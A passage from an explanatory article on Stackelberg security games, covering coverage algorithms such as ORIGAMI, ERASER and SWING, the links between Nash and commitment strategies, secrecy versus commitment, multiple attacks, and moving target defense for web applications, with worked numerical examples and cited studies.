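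In the original three-server example, ORIGAMI starts with A, which is worth 8. Bringing A down to 6, the value of B, takes 0.2 of a unit. Bringing A and B down to 3, the value of C, takes another 0.3 of a unit for each. This leaves 0.2 of a unit to divide among the three servers in the ratio 1/10 : 1/10 : 1/5. A and B receive 0.05 each and C receives 0.10, which gives the same coverage probabilities as before, (0.55, 0.35, 0.10).

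With the less attractive C, lowering A and B from 6 to 1 would take a whole unit, but only 0.8 is left. ORIGAMI therefore never includes C and gives A and B another 0.4 each. The paper's printed pseudocode reverses the stopping test, so its prose description is the better guide for implementing the algorithm.

The procedure also shows how much each increase in the budget achieves. Below, a budget of 0.2 means a unit that is active a fifth of the time.

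| Budget | Common attack value | Coverage of A, B and C | Tie-break selects | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 0.2, 0, 0 | B | −6 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.5, 0.3, 0 | B | −3.3 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | B | −2.85 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 | A | −0.4 |
| 2.8 | −2 | 1, 0.8, 1 | A | 2 |

While A is the only attractive target, protection lowers the attacker's payoff at a rate of 10 per unit. The rate falls to 5 when the defender must protect both A and B, and to 2.5 when it must protect all three servers. Protection beyond 2.8 units can't reduce the attacker's best payoff, because A and C already have full coverage.

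Lerma and colleagues give ORIGAMI's running time as proportional to n², where n is the number of targets, because it may take n rounds and update up to n coverage probabilities in each. They reduce this to n log n by sorting all the covered and uncovered attacker payoffs into one list. While v lies between two neighbouring values on the list, the same targets have no coverage, partial coverage or full coverage, so v can be found by solving one linear equation. The algorithm finds the right interval by repeatedly halving the list. For a million targets, n² is 10¹² and n log n is about 2 × 10⁷. When a covered attack is worth nothing to the attacker and no target needs full coverage, they reduce the running time further, to proportional to n.

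### Where the defender's payoffs come in

The formula for x_k contains only the attacker's payoffs. If C held more sensitive records, so that the defender's loss there was 80 rather than 8, the coverage with one unit would still be (0.55, 0.35, 0.10). Likewise, in the earlier game with three equally attractive targets, the SSE covers each target with probability 1/3, however much the defender's stakes differ.

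The defender's payoffs break the tie by determining which target in the attack set the attacker is assumed to choose. In the example with sensitive records, the defender expects −2.85 if the attacker chooses B and −71.9 if it chooses C.

As in the earlier illustration, the defender can make the attacker choose B by shifting a little coverage. Moving one percentage point from B to C makes B strictly best for the attacker, with a payoff of 2.6 compared with 2.5 for A, and lowers the defender's payoff only from −2.85 to −2.94. However, this works only if the attacker knows the payoffs and coverage accurately enough to notice a difference of 0.1.

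The defender's payoffs can also matter when a target is fully covered. Suppose the protection service only slows an intruder on A, so a covered attack there still gives the attacker 4 and the defender −5. The other payoffs are those of the original example, and the defender has two units. The attacker can always get 4 from A, so v cannot fall below 4. Keeping v at 4 requires full coverage on A, 0.2 on B and none on C, which leaves 0.8 of a unit unused.

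Putting the spare protection on B would make the defender worse off. With coverage of 0.2 on B, the attacker is indifferent between A and B, and the tie-break selects B, which gives the defender −4.2. If B had full coverage, the attacker would strictly prefer A, and the defender would get −5. The defender does better to leave the spare protection unused or put it on C. For this situation, Lerma and colleagues add a final step to their algorithm that checks whether the defender would gain by reducing coverage on some target until the attacker was willing to strike it.

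### One linear program per target

The coverage probabilities also make Conitzer and Sandholm's method practical for large games. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr rewrite each program in terms of the probabilities that units guard targets. For identical units, the program for target t is:

maximise Uu_d(t) + x_t ΔU_d(t)

subject to

- Uu_a(k) − x_k ΔU_a(k) ≤ Uu_a(t) − x_t ΔU_a(t) for every target k
- 0 ≤ x_k ≤ 1 for every target k
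- x_1 + x_2 + … + x_K ≤ M

The first constraint makes t a best response for the attacker. In the running example with one unit, the program for A maximizes coverage on A while keeping A at least as attractive to the attacker as B and C. The maximum is 0.55, which gives the defender a payoff of −3.4. The program for B gives B a coverage of 0.35 and the defender a payoff of −2.85, and the program for C gives 0.10 and −7.1. All three programs return the same coverage probabilities for the three targets, and the defender keeps the solution for B because it has the highest payoff.

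Solving the separate programs takes more work than running ORIGAMI but covers more games. The programs still give the right answer if protection fails to deter the attacker at some targets, and a defender can add variables for units that differ. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* (2011) showed that the separate programs can be merged into a single linear program.

Kiekintveld and colleagues used a different single program, called ERASER (Efficient Randomized Allocation of SEcurity Resources). Each target has a variable that equals 1 if it is attacked and 0 otherwise, and exactly one target is attacked. The other constraints tie the defender's payoff to the attacked target and require that target to be in the attack set. Programs that mix whole-number and continuous variables are generally harder to solve, but an extension called ERASER-C can also represent tours of several targets and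 units with different capabilities.

When each unit guards a single target, the coverage from any of these methods is also a Nash equilibrium strategy in the simultaneous version of the game. Some later models recalculate the formula whenever a successful attack removes a target.

### Runtimes and deployments

Kiekintveld and colleagues compared their algorithms ERASER and ORIGAMI with DOBSS, then the fastest method for general Stackelberg games, on games with random payoffs. They used desktop-scale machines with 2 gigabytes of memory. With 20 targets and 5 units, DOBSS took 4.68 minutes on average and ERASER took 0.002 seconds. DOBSS ran out of memory on larger games. ERASER solved games with 3,000 targets and 25 units in about 13 minutes, and ORIGAMI solved them in seconds. In a single trial with a million targets and 10,000 units, ORIGAMI finished in 1.51 hours.

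Two security agencies used software based on these games. The police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR in August 2007 to place vehicle checkpoints and schedule dog patrols. By January 2009, officers at these checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles. The US Federal Air Marshal Service started using a program called IRIS in October 2009 to schedule marshals on international flights, initially in a limited pilot. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) describe both programs in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police*.

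Security experts had to supply the programs with payoffs for every target. For one week of 2,571 flights, four payoffs per flight would have required 10,284 entries. With IRIS, the experts instead entered values for attributes of flights, and the program calculated each flight's payoffs from them. This reduced the number of entries to 114 in a test on real data. The coverage depends mainly on the attacker's payoffs, but these were also the experts' estimates.

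In simulations of four of the airport's dog-patrol games, three dog teams with optimised coverage gave the defender an average payoff of 1.11, while six teams assigned to terminals with equal probability gave −1.47. The simulated attacker followed the model's assumptions exactly, so optimised coverage had to do at least as well as equal coverage with the same number of teams. But the simulations also show that optimising coverage can raise the defender's payoff more than doubling the number of teams does.

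Evidence from the field is weaker. Checkpoints detected 4 drug offences in the fifteen months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, but Jain and colleagues caution that the number of checkpoints had changed too. People caught with drugs also differ from the attackers in the model, who study the probabilities before choosing a target. A controlled trial would have required the airport to alternate between scheduling methods for months while traffic, threats and everything else stayed the same.

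The clearest practical gain may have been removing patterns from the checkpoint schedules. The airport's earlier schedules were meant to be random, but they never used the same checkpoint on two consecutive days. In simulations, an attacker who watched for some weeks could exploit this.

### Targets that need a team

Defensive resources aren't always interchangeable. To remove a software vulnerability, for example, an analyst may have to trace its cause, a developer write a patch and a tester check it. *Teamwork Makes the Defense Work* (Liu, Bazzi and colleagues, 2025) models such targets. Each target has the usual four payoffs but consists of several tasks, and counts as covered only if the team finishes all of them. Team members have limited working hours and take different amounts of time over each task. The tasks may also have to be done in a fixed order.

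ORIGAMI fails here because no single budget describes what the team can do. Suppose that in one week a team can secure either server A alone or servers B and C together. A budget of two servers would allow coverage probabilities of (0.8, 0.6, 0.6) for A, B and C. The team cannot achieve these because it never covers A and B in the same week, so the probabilities for A and B cannot add up to more than 1.

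The formula for x_k still gives the coverage needed to hold the attacker to a proposed value v. If the team can't achieve that coverage, it can't achieve any lower v either, because a lower v requires at least as much coverage on every target. This allows a binary search, which Liu and colleagues implement in an algorithm called SWING:

1. Start with a range for v that runs from the attacker's highest covered payoff to its highest uncovered payoff.
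2. Take the midpoint and use the formula to calculate the coverage it requires.
3. Check whether some random mixture of feasible work plans provides this coverage.
4. If so, continue with the lower half of the range. If not, continue with the upper half.
5. Stop when the range is narrow enough.

In the three-server example, the range runs from −2 to 8. The midpoint, 3, requires coverage of (0.5, 0.3, 0), which the team can provide by working on A in 50% of weeks and on B in 30%. The next midpoint, 0.5, requires 0.75 on A and 0.55 on B, which add up to more than 1, so the search moves back up. It converges on v = 2, with coverage of (0.6, 0.4, 0.2). The team works on A in 60% of weeks and on B in the other 40%, and it also secures C in half of its weeks on B. The attacker strikes B, and the defender's expected payoff is −2.4.

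Checking a mixture takes the most computation, because the number of possible work plans doubles with each additional target. SWING starts with a few plans and repeatedly adds the one that would help most, which is called column generation. If tasks have to follow an order, even deciding whether the team can finish a given plan in time is a difficult scheduling problem. SWING then uses heuristics, so its answer may not be optimal.

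Liu and colleagues compared SWING with a commercial solver on random games. Without ordering constraints, the solver reached the one-hour limit at 13 targets, while SWING took 223 seconds on average. The average speed-up is 16-fold in the paper's evaluation but only twofold in its introduction. With ordering constraints, the solver finished none of the games within an hour. These games are much smaller than the million-target games that ORIGAMI handled in 2009, which suggests that the earlier results depended heavily on interchangeable units.

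Liu and colleagues also applied SWING to 20 weeks of records from a large technology company. Its 38 analysts received about 50 urgent vulnerability reports a week, more than they could handle, so they chose a random subset that fitted their working hours. Against a simulated attacker who knew the defender's strategy, SWING raised the average detection rate for high-risk vulnerabilities from 10% to 90.91%. The comparison used past workloads and assumed payoffs, so it doesn't measure a reduction in real attacks. In other simulations, making the existing analysts faster improved the defender's payoff more than increasing their number by the same percentage.

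## Does it matter what the attacker sees and how many targets it strikes? Results from 2010 on

The strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) assumes that the attacker learns the coverage probabilities before it strikes. This assumption may not hold in moving target defense, which is meant to make reconnaissance harder. An attacker may also skip surveillance because it costs too much or because the protection is hard to see. If the attacker chooses without knowing the coverage, the players in effect move simultaneously, and the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium.

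In some games, the leader's best strategy depends on whether the follower can see it. In the earlier game with rows a and b, the row player should commit to an even mixture if the column player can see it, but should always play a if not. In a 2010 conference paper and a longer version in 2011, Korzhyk and colleagues showed that in many security games the same coverage is right in both cases, so the defender doesn't need to know whether the attacker is watching.

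### Why the coverage stays the same

Their proof pairs each security game with a zero-sum game in which the attacker's payoffs are unchanged and the defender's payoffs are the negatives of the attacker's. If the attacker strikes target k with probability y_k, each unit of extra coverage there is worth y_k ΔU_d(k) to the defender in the original game and y_k ΔU_a(k) in the zero-sum game.

We can multiply each attack probability by ΔU_d(k)/ΔU_a(k) and rescale the results to add up to 1. Against these new probabilities, the defender in the twin ranks all coverages as it did in the original game. The attacker has no reason to change its strategy, because it strikes the same targets in different proportions. Each Nash equilibrium of the original game therefore matches one in the twin with the same coverage.

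In a zero-sum game, the defender's Nash strategies are those that minimize the attacker's best payoff, so this holds in the security game too. Nash equilibria of zero-sum games are also interchangeable, meaning that if the players take their strategies from different equilibria, the result is still an equilibrium. The defender therefore doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the attacker is playing.

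The attacker's payoff is the same in every equilibrium, but the defender's may not be. In one of the paper's examples, the defender has one unit and two targets. It gains 1 from catching the attacker at target 1, 2 from catching it at target 2, and nothing otherwise. The attacker gets 2 from target 1 if it is uncovered and 1 if it is covered. It gets 1 from target 2 if it is uncovered and 0 if it is covered. The defender's only Nash strategy is to guard target 1 all the time, which makes both targets worth 1 to the attacker. If the attacker always strikes target 1, the defender gets 1. If it strikes target 2 a third of the time, which is also an equilibrium, the defender gets 2/3.

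To connect this with commitment, Korzhyk and colleagues need one condition on schedules, the sets of targets that one unit guards at the same time. Any subset of a schedule must also be a schedule, so a unit can always leave out some of the targets it could guard. A unit that guards a single server meets the condition automatically.

Suppose an SSE coverage left the attacker with more than v, the lowest value to which the defender can hold it. The defender could instead start from a coverage that holds the attacker to v and reduce the coverage of the targets in the original attack set until each was worth slightly more than v, which the condition allows. The attacker would then strike one of these targets, because all the others would be worth at most v. Each would be worth less to the attacker than it was originally, so each would have more coverage, and the defender would do better whichever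 one the attacker struck. The original coverage therefore can't have been optimal. It follows that every SSE coverage minimises the attacker's best payoff, which makes it a Nash coverage as well.

Without the condition, the two can differ greatly. In another example, one unit guards either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and the attacker has no interest in 3 or 4. Target 1 is worth 5 to the attacker uncovered and 2 covered, while target 2 is worth 4 uncovered and 3 covered. An attack on target 1 gives the defender 9 if the target is uncovered and 10 if it is covered, while an attack on target 2 gives it −3 or −2. A defender who can commit guards targets 1 and 2 half the time, because with any more coverage the attacker would switch to target 2. The attacker strikes target 1, and the defender gets 9.5. If the attacker can't see the coverage, the defender has no reason to guard targets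 3 and 4, so it always guards 1 and 2. The attacker then strikes target 2, and the defender gets −2.

Such cases seem to be uncommon. For each of many settings, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets. With a single attack and schedules of two or three targets, the SSE coverage failed to be a Nash coverage in fewer than 6% of games, and the share fell to zero as the number of schedules grew.

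### The running example without surveillance

For the three servers and one protection unit, the Nash coverage is the same as the SSE coverage, (0.55, 0.35, 0.10). Each server is worth 2.5 to the attacker, so it is willing to strike any of them. In equilibrium, its attack probabilities must also leave the defender with no reason to move coverage from one server to another:

12 y_A = 9 y_B = 9 y_C

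Since the probabilities add up to 1, the attacker strikes A, B and C with probabilities 3/11, 4/11 and 4/11. It strikes A least often, although both sides consider A the most important server, because coverage helps the defender most there. The defender's expected payoff is

(3/11)(−3.4) + (4/11)(−2.85) + (4/11)(−7.1) ≈ −4.55.

The defender's payoff in the SSE was −2.85. The coverage and the attacker's payoff are unchanged, and the difference comes only from which server the attacker chooses among three that it values equally. The defender can use the SSE coverage without knowing whether the attacker is watching, but it isn't guaranteed the SSE payoff.

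Even the −4.55 depends on the attacker mixing in exactly these proportions, and the attacker gains nothing by doing so. If it always struck C, it would still get 2.5, but the defender would get −7.1. A defender who wants a guarantee can use its maximin coverage, which maximises its worst-case payoff. Here that coverage is about (0.45, 0.16, 0.38) and gives the defender −4.55 whichever target the attacker strikes.

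| Attacker's behaviour | Defender's payoff, SSE and Nash coverage | Defender's payoff, maximin coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the coverage, breaks ties in the defender's favour | −2.85 | −4.55 |
| Mixes as in the Nash equilibrium | −4.55 | −4.55 |
| Always strikes C | −7.1 | −4.55 |

The earlier three-target game, with SSE coverage of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and maximin coverage of (6/11, 3/11, 2/11), follows the same pattern. Korzhyk and colleagues set the defender's reward for catching the attacker at 1, 2 or 3, depending on the target, and the defender's payoff from an uncovered attack at 0. With equal coverage, the defender gets 1 if the attacker sees the coverage and breaks the tie in the defender's favour. The defender gets 6/11 on average in the Nash equilibrium, and 1/3 if the attacker always strikes target 1. Maximin coverage gives the defender 6/11 in all three cases.

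Korzhyk and colleagues also consider a defender who knows only the probability p that the attacker will see the coverage. This is the commitment model when p is 1 and the simultaneous-move game when p is 0. For values of p in between, a coverage that is optimal in both models remains an equilibrium strategy. The defender can't gain by changing it, because it is an SSE strategy if the attacker sees the coverage and a best response to the attacker's Nash mixture if the attacker doesn't. With p = 1/2, the defender's expected payoff in the running example is about −3.7.

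When the SSE and Nash strategies differ, the defender's strategy in this model may match neither, and the defender may even have to choose at random which probabilities to commit to. Korzhyk (2013), in *Security Games*, gives an iterative algorithm for such cases.

### When the defender can steer the attacker

The −2.85 also requires a watching attacker to choose B over two servers that it values equally. In the earlier examples, the defender could induce this choice by shifting a little coverage. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) examines when this adjustment works.

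They prove that the adjustment works if any subset of a schedule is also a schedule and the target that the attacker is supposed to strike has some coverage. The defender can then remove a little coverage from that target alone. In the running example with one protection unit, B has coverage of 0.35, so the adjustment works.

It fails if the budget is exactly 0.2. The defender then spends all of it on A, which lowers A's value to the attacker to 6, the same as an uncovered B. In the SSE, the attacker chooses B and the defender gets −6. But the defender can't break the tie, because B has no coverage to remove and there is no budget left to add to A. If the attacker strikes A instead, the defender gets −7.6. Any budget slightly above 0.2 avoids this problem.

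Rigid schedules cause more serious problems. In one of the paper's examples, a single unit guards either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone.

| Target | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | 4 | −8 | 30 | −3 |

In the SSE, the defender divides the unit's time equally between the two schedules. Targets 1, 2 and 3 are then each worth 0 to the attacker, and target 4 is worth −2. The tie-break selects target 2, which would give the defender 50. However, the attacker strictly prefers target 3 if the defender guards the group slightly less than half the time, and target 1 if the defender guards it slightly more. No choice of coverage makes target 2 the attacker's only best choice, and near the SSE coverage the defender can secure only about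 0.

The defender can do better by guarding the group with probability 9/14 and target 4 with probability 5/14. Targets 1 and 4 are then equally attractive, and a tiny reduction in target 4's coverage makes the attacker choose target 4, which gives the defender about 8.8. Guo and colleagues call this solution an inducible Stackelberg equilibrium, the best outcome the defender can bring about without relying on the attacker to break ties in the defender's favour. They use a linear program to find the targets that can be the attacker's only best choice, then solve the game for those targets. In their tests, this took about as long as computing an ordinary SSE.

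Across ten settings with 400 to 800 targets and three or five units, the defender's SSE payoff was higher than the defender could guarantee in 18% to 38% of random games. In 4% to 14% of games, a different strategy would have guaranteed the defender more. These games had only 18 to 30 schedules, each covering 24 to 42 targets, so the defender had much less flexibility than a service that guards one server at a time. The results would matter more for a sensor at a network gateway, which monitors every machine behind it and can't exclude any.

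### Secrecy or commitment

Commitment can be valuable, but police forces also conceal some of their presence by using plainclothes officers and unmarked cars. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) models a defender who can hide some of its units.

In their example, a police station protects three districts, A, B and C. Each day it has either one or two patrol units, with equal probability. An attacker gains 12 from attacking A or B unguarded and 2 from attacking C unguarded, and the station loses the same amount. Both get 0 if the attacked district is guarded.

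If the station reveals both units on a two-unit day and commits to a coverage, its best choice is (7/8, 7/8, 1/4), which gives it −1.5. If it always hides the second unit instead, an attacker who sees one unit can't tell which kind of day it is. The station covers A and B half the time each on one-unit days and guards both all the time on two-unit days. Averaged over the two kinds of day, A and B are each worth 3 to the attacker, more than C, so it attacks one of them. The station gets 0 on two-unit days, 1.5 more than when it reveals both units, and still gets −6 on one-unit days.

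The comparison reverses if the station gains 8 from catching the attacker in C. With coverage (7/8, 7/8, 1/4), the attacker values the three districts equally, and the tie-break now selects C. The station gets 0.5 from commitment and still gets 0 from secrecy.

Guo, An and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games secrecy is at least as good as commitment for the defender, however many units it has. Commitment offers no advantage over Nash play in these games, and an attacker who doesn't know how many units the defender has can't tailor its attack to that number. In games that aren't zero-sum, a defender who chooses secrecy gives up the chance to use commitment to steer the attacker towards targets where an attack does less damage.

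They then simulated games with 20 targets and between one and eight units, varying how closely the players' payoffs were opposed. On a scale from 0 for unrelated payoffs to 1 for a zero-sum game, secrecy was better on average only above about 0.93. They suggest this explains why secrecy is common, since many security problems are close to zero-sum. The result can also be an argument for commitment, because secrecy loses its advantage after a fairly small departure from zero-sum payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the games behind deployed systems weren't zero-sum.

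Two other arguments support commitment. Korzhyk and colleagues cite a terrorist manual which shows that attackers collect much of their planning information from public sources. They also note that an attacker who sees the coverage doesn't need to know the defender's payoffs. A Nash attacker does, because its attack probabilities depend on them, and that is a lot to assume about an outsider.

In 1995, the economist Kyle Bagwell questioned whether committing to a definite action gives the leader any advantage if the follower observes it with some error. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues report that later work, starting with Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens in 1997, found that the leader keeps its advantage if it commits to a mixed strategy, as defenders do in security games.

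The two sides of this debate disagree about whether to reveal the coverage probabilities and the number of units. Neither recommends revealing where a unit is at a given moment.

### Several attacks at once

In the models so far, the attacker strikes one target, but it may also strike several at once and collect a payoff from each. Korzhyk and colleagues show that the SSE coverage may then no longer be a Nash coverage, even when each unit guards a single target.

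In one of their examples, the defender has one unit and the attacker strikes two of three targets.

| Target | Attacker, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | −9 | −10 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The attacker always strikes target 1, because that target is worth more to it even when covered than either of the others is when uncovered. If the attacker can't see the coverage, the defender can't influence where the second attack goes. Protection improves the defender's payoff by 2 at target 1 and by at most 1 elsewhere, so the defender keeps its unit on target 1. The attacker strikes targets 1 and 2, and the defender gets −10.

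A defender who can commit mainly wants to keep the attacker away from target 2. It guards targets 1 and 2 half the time each, which makes targets 2 and 3 equally attractive. The tie-break sends the second attack to target 3, and the defender gets −2. This isn't a Nash coverage, because if the attacks on targets 1 and 3 were certain, the defender would do better by moving all its protection to target 1. Covering target 2 helps only by deterring an attack there, which requires the attacker to see the coverage.

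With a single attack, by contrast, the defender always puts the unit on target 1, whether it commits first or plays a Nash equilibrium. Korzhyk and colleagues found that in random games with two or three attacks, the SSE coverage was often not a Nash coverage, across a wide range of budgets and schedule sizes.

In the running example, the defender's coverage stays the same when the attacker gets a second strike. Doubling the attacker's Nash probabilities gives (6/11, 8/11, 8/11). None exceeds 1, so an attacker with two strikes can use them, and (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) is still a Nash coverage. It is also still the SSE coverage. The promised payoff is −6.25, from attacks on A and B, while the Nash payoff is about −9.09.

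Attacks on several targets at once also make a Nash equilibrium easier to compute than a Stackelberg strategy. The opposite is true in general two-player games, where computers can find a Stackelberg strategy quickly but no fast method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium. In *Security Games with Multiple Attacker Resources*, Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2011) give an algorithm that finds a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time by gradually increasing the defender's budget and updating the equilibrium as it goes. They prove that these equilibria are interchangeable too, but that finding a Stackelberg strategy is NP-hard. A defender facing several simultaneous attacks may therefore be unable to compute the best commitment in a large game, and it is in these games that the best commitment could differ from Nash play.

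*Additive Security Games* (Clanin and Bhattacharya, 2022) gives a more transparent method for finding Nash equilibria when identical units each guard one target. The method sorts targets by how often the attacker strikes them and how often the defender guards them: never, sometimes or always. Only some of the nine combinations can occur together, which leaves seven types of equilibrium. The algorithm checks each type using explicit formulas. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of targets, or with the square if a covered attack is worth nothing to the attacker.

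These methods assume that losses add up across targets. Wang and Shroff (2017), in *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, give a counterexample in which two nodes connect the halves of a network. Destroying one has little effect, but destroying both splits the network.

When an attacker must take out two nodes to split a network, coverage probabilities alone don't determine how often the attack succeeds. Suppose the defender covers each node with probability 0.5. If it always guards exactly one of them, chosen at random, an attack on both never splits the network. If it guards both half the time and neither the other half, the attack succeeds half the time.

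Wang and Shroff therefore work out how much each group of targets is worth beyond its smaller subgroups, and keep track of the groups where this amount isn't zero. They show that solving the game is then equivalent to finding the single best feasible assignment of units in a problem where the value of guarding targets together isn't the sum of their separate values. This problem is manageable for some structures, such as tree-shaped and sparse networks, but NP-hard in general.

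Clanin and Bhattacharya show that every non-additive game has a unique nearest additive game, and suggest that a defender could solve that game as an approximation. But an additive game values each node separately, so it can't represent that guarding either of the two connecting nodes is enough to keep the network connected.

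## Randomly switching a system's configuration, 2014 to 2020

A defender that switches configurations chooses which version of the system to run rather than which target to guard. Suppose a company has written its web application in both PHP and Python and runs one version at a time. Each version has its own flaws, and an attack on a flaw in the PHP version fails while the Python version is running.

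In 2014, Kevin Carter, James Riordan and Hamed Okhravi used a leader-follower game to choose among computing platforms. Their defender favours platforms that differ from one another instead of choosing uniformly at random. Vadlamudi, Sengupta and colleagues (2016), in *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, added uncertainty about the attacker. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a probability of choosing each configuration, knowing how likely each attacker type is but not which type it will face.

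### From targets to attacks

The four-payoff model still applies if each attack is treated as a target. An attack counts as covered when the live configuration lacks the flaw the attack exploits.

| Moving protection | Switching configurations |
|---|---|
| Target k | An attack on a particular flaw |
| Target is covered | The live configuration lacks the flaw |
| Coverage probability x_k | Total probability of the configurations that lack the flaw |
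| Budget of M units | One live configuration, so the probabilities p_c add up to 1 |
| Payoffs if uncovered | Each player's payoff if the attack works |
| Payoffs if covered | Each player's payoff if the attack fails |

For example, suppose one attack works only on the PHP version and another only on the Python version. A successful PHP attack gives the attacker 9 and the defender −10. A successful Python attack gives them 6 and −6, and a failed attack gives both players 0. If PHP is live with probability p, the attacker expects 9p from the PHP attack and 6(1 − p) from the Python attack. Both equal 3.6 when p = 0.4. The defender then expects −4 from the PHP attack and −3.6 from the Python attack, so the tie-break selects the Python attack.

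Under uniform switching, the PHP attack would be worth 4.5 to the attacker and the Python attack 3, so the attacker would choose the PHP attack. The defender would then get −5 instead of the optimal −3.6. The earlier coverage formula gives the same optimum. The PHP attack needs coverage of (9 − 3.6)/9 = 0.6, which is the probability that Python is live.

The correspondence starts to fail with more than two configurations. If each of n configurations has a different flaw, the live one exposes the defender to one attack and blocks the other n − 1. The coverage probabilities then add up to n − 1, not 1. If configurations share flaws, the total depends on which one is live. Switching can't stop an attack that works on every configuration, so the coverage of that attack is always zero.

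Each configuration also protects against a fixed set of attacks. A Python application is immune to every flaw specific to PHP, and the defender can't give up some of that immunity to gain protection elsewhere. The guarantee that an SSE coverage is also a Nash coverage depends on the defender being able to make such trades, so it doesn't extend to these games.

A model may also need more than two outcomes per attack. Vadlamudi and colleagues include an attack that combines a MySQL database injection with a Python exploit. The defender's payoff is −10 if both parts work, −5 if only the Python part works, 2 if only the MySQL part works and 10 if neither does.

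### A first web application with hand-set payoffs

Vadlamudi and colleagues considered a web application that could use either Python or PHP, with either MySQL or PostgreSQL as its database. The best strategy runs Python with MySQL 43% of the time, Python with PostgreSQL 41% and PHP with PostgreSQL 16%. It gives the defender a payoff of 0.91, compared with −0.55 for uniform switching.

The positive result depends on attackers who try and fail, because the payoffs reward the defender for the information that failed attacks reveal about the attacker. Under the best strategy, two of the four attacker types, making up 85% of the expected attackers, are indifferent between attacking and doing nothing. The tie-breaking rule is that they attack. If both did nothing, the defender's payoff would be about −1.06. Running PostgreSQL with PHP slightly more often would break the tie only if the attackers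 noticed the difference.

### Payoffs from vulnerability scores

In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Strategy Generation for Moving Target Defense*, Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2017) built a working version of this application, with software that translates it between the languages and databases. They replaced the hand-set payoffs with scores from the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known software flaws.

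The database rates flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An impact score measures the harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system. An exploitability score reflects the access an attacker needs, how complex the attack is and whether it requires an account. A base score combines the two. In the model, when an attack succeeds, the attacker gains the base score and the defender loses the impact score. Both players get 0 if the attack fails or the attacker chooses not to attack.

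Each attacker type has a level of expertise from 0 to 10 in certain technologies. It can use an attack if it has expertise in the affected technology at least as high as the attack's exploitability score. The defender's experts estimate how likely each type is.

| Attacker type | Expertise | Probability | Available attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script kiddie | PHP 4, MySQL 4 | 0.15 | 34 |
| Database hacker | MySQL 10, PostgreSQL 8 | 0.35 | 269 |
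| Mainstream hacker | Python 4, PHP 6, MySQL 5 | 0.50 | 48 |

### The Bayesian Stackelberg program

Let π_l be the probability of attacker type l, and R_d(a, c) and R_a(a, c) the players' payoffs when attack a meets configuration c. The defender's problem is to

maximise Σ_l π_l Σ_c p_c R_d(a_l, c)

subject to

- Σ_c p_c = 1, with every p_c at least 0
- Σ_c p_c R_a(a_l, c) ≥ Σ_c p_c R_a(a, c) for every type l and every attack a available to it.

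The second constraint makes a_l the best attack for type l. Sengupta and colleagues use a single program with a 0-or-1 variable for each attack, much as ERASER has one for each target. Using a separate linear program for each combination of best attacks would mean solving 34 × 269 × 48, or about 439,000, programs. The problem is NP-hard when there are several attacker types.

The mix of attacker types can determine whether switching is worthwhile. In the two-configuration example, suppose some attackers know only the PHP attack and the rest can use either attack. If the PHP specialists make up 30% of attackers, the defender should still run PHP 40% of the time, for a payoff of −3.72. If they make up half, the defender should always run Python, which the specialists cannot attack, for a payoff of −3. Switching stops being worthwhile when the specialists' share reaches three eighths.

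For the web application, the best strategy is to run PostgreSQL with PHP half the time and PostgreSQL with Python the other half. This gives the defender a payoff of −3.25, compared with −5 for uniform switching. It never uses the two MySQL configurations, so a defender shouldn't necessarily use every configuration available.

Sengupta and colleagues also solved the game repeatedly with different flaws removed, to find which ones to fix first. Finding the best single flaw to fix took just over three minutes, but finding the best pair took about seven hours. Finding the best three of the 287 flaws would require solving about 3.9 million optimization problems.

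### Adding the cost of switching

Switching can slow the service, and changing databases means converting and copying data. The experts who wrote the switching software set the cost at 2 for a change of language, 5 or 6 for a change of database and 9 or 10 for both. If K_ij is the cost of moving from configuration i to j, the program subtracts

α Σ_i Σ_j K_ij p_i p_j

from the defender's payoff, where α is the weight on switching costs. The product p_i p_j is the probability that the system is in i and moves to j, if the defender draws each configuration independently of the last.

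In the two-configuration example, the system switches in 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of periods. If each switch costs 2 and α = 1, the defender's total falls from −3.6 to −4.56. If a switch costs more than 5, the defender does better by running Python all the time, for a total of −6.

The best strategy for the web application, alternating between the two PostgreSQL configurations, also had a low switching cost, averaging 1 per period compared with 4.25 for uniform switching. Sengupta and colleagues therefore raised the cost of switching between those two configurations from 2 to 10 and tested their method again. The program's solution stayed the same while α was at most 0.3, but changed to uniform switching when α was between 0.4 and 1.2.

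That change appears to be an error caused by an approximation. With the higher cost, alternating between the PostgreSQL configurations has a switching cost of 5 per period, compared with 5.25 for uniform switching. Uniform switching is therefore less secure and also has the higher switching cost, whatever the value of α. Because products of two unknowns are hard to optimise, the program replaces each p_i p_j with a new variable that has to satisfy only some of the same constraints. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that this can distort the objective.

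The printed constraints are even looser, because they allow the new variables to describe a system that never moves, which makes the switching cost zero for any p. The reported strategies change with α, so the software presumably differed from the printed program.

### Why the next move depends on the current configuration

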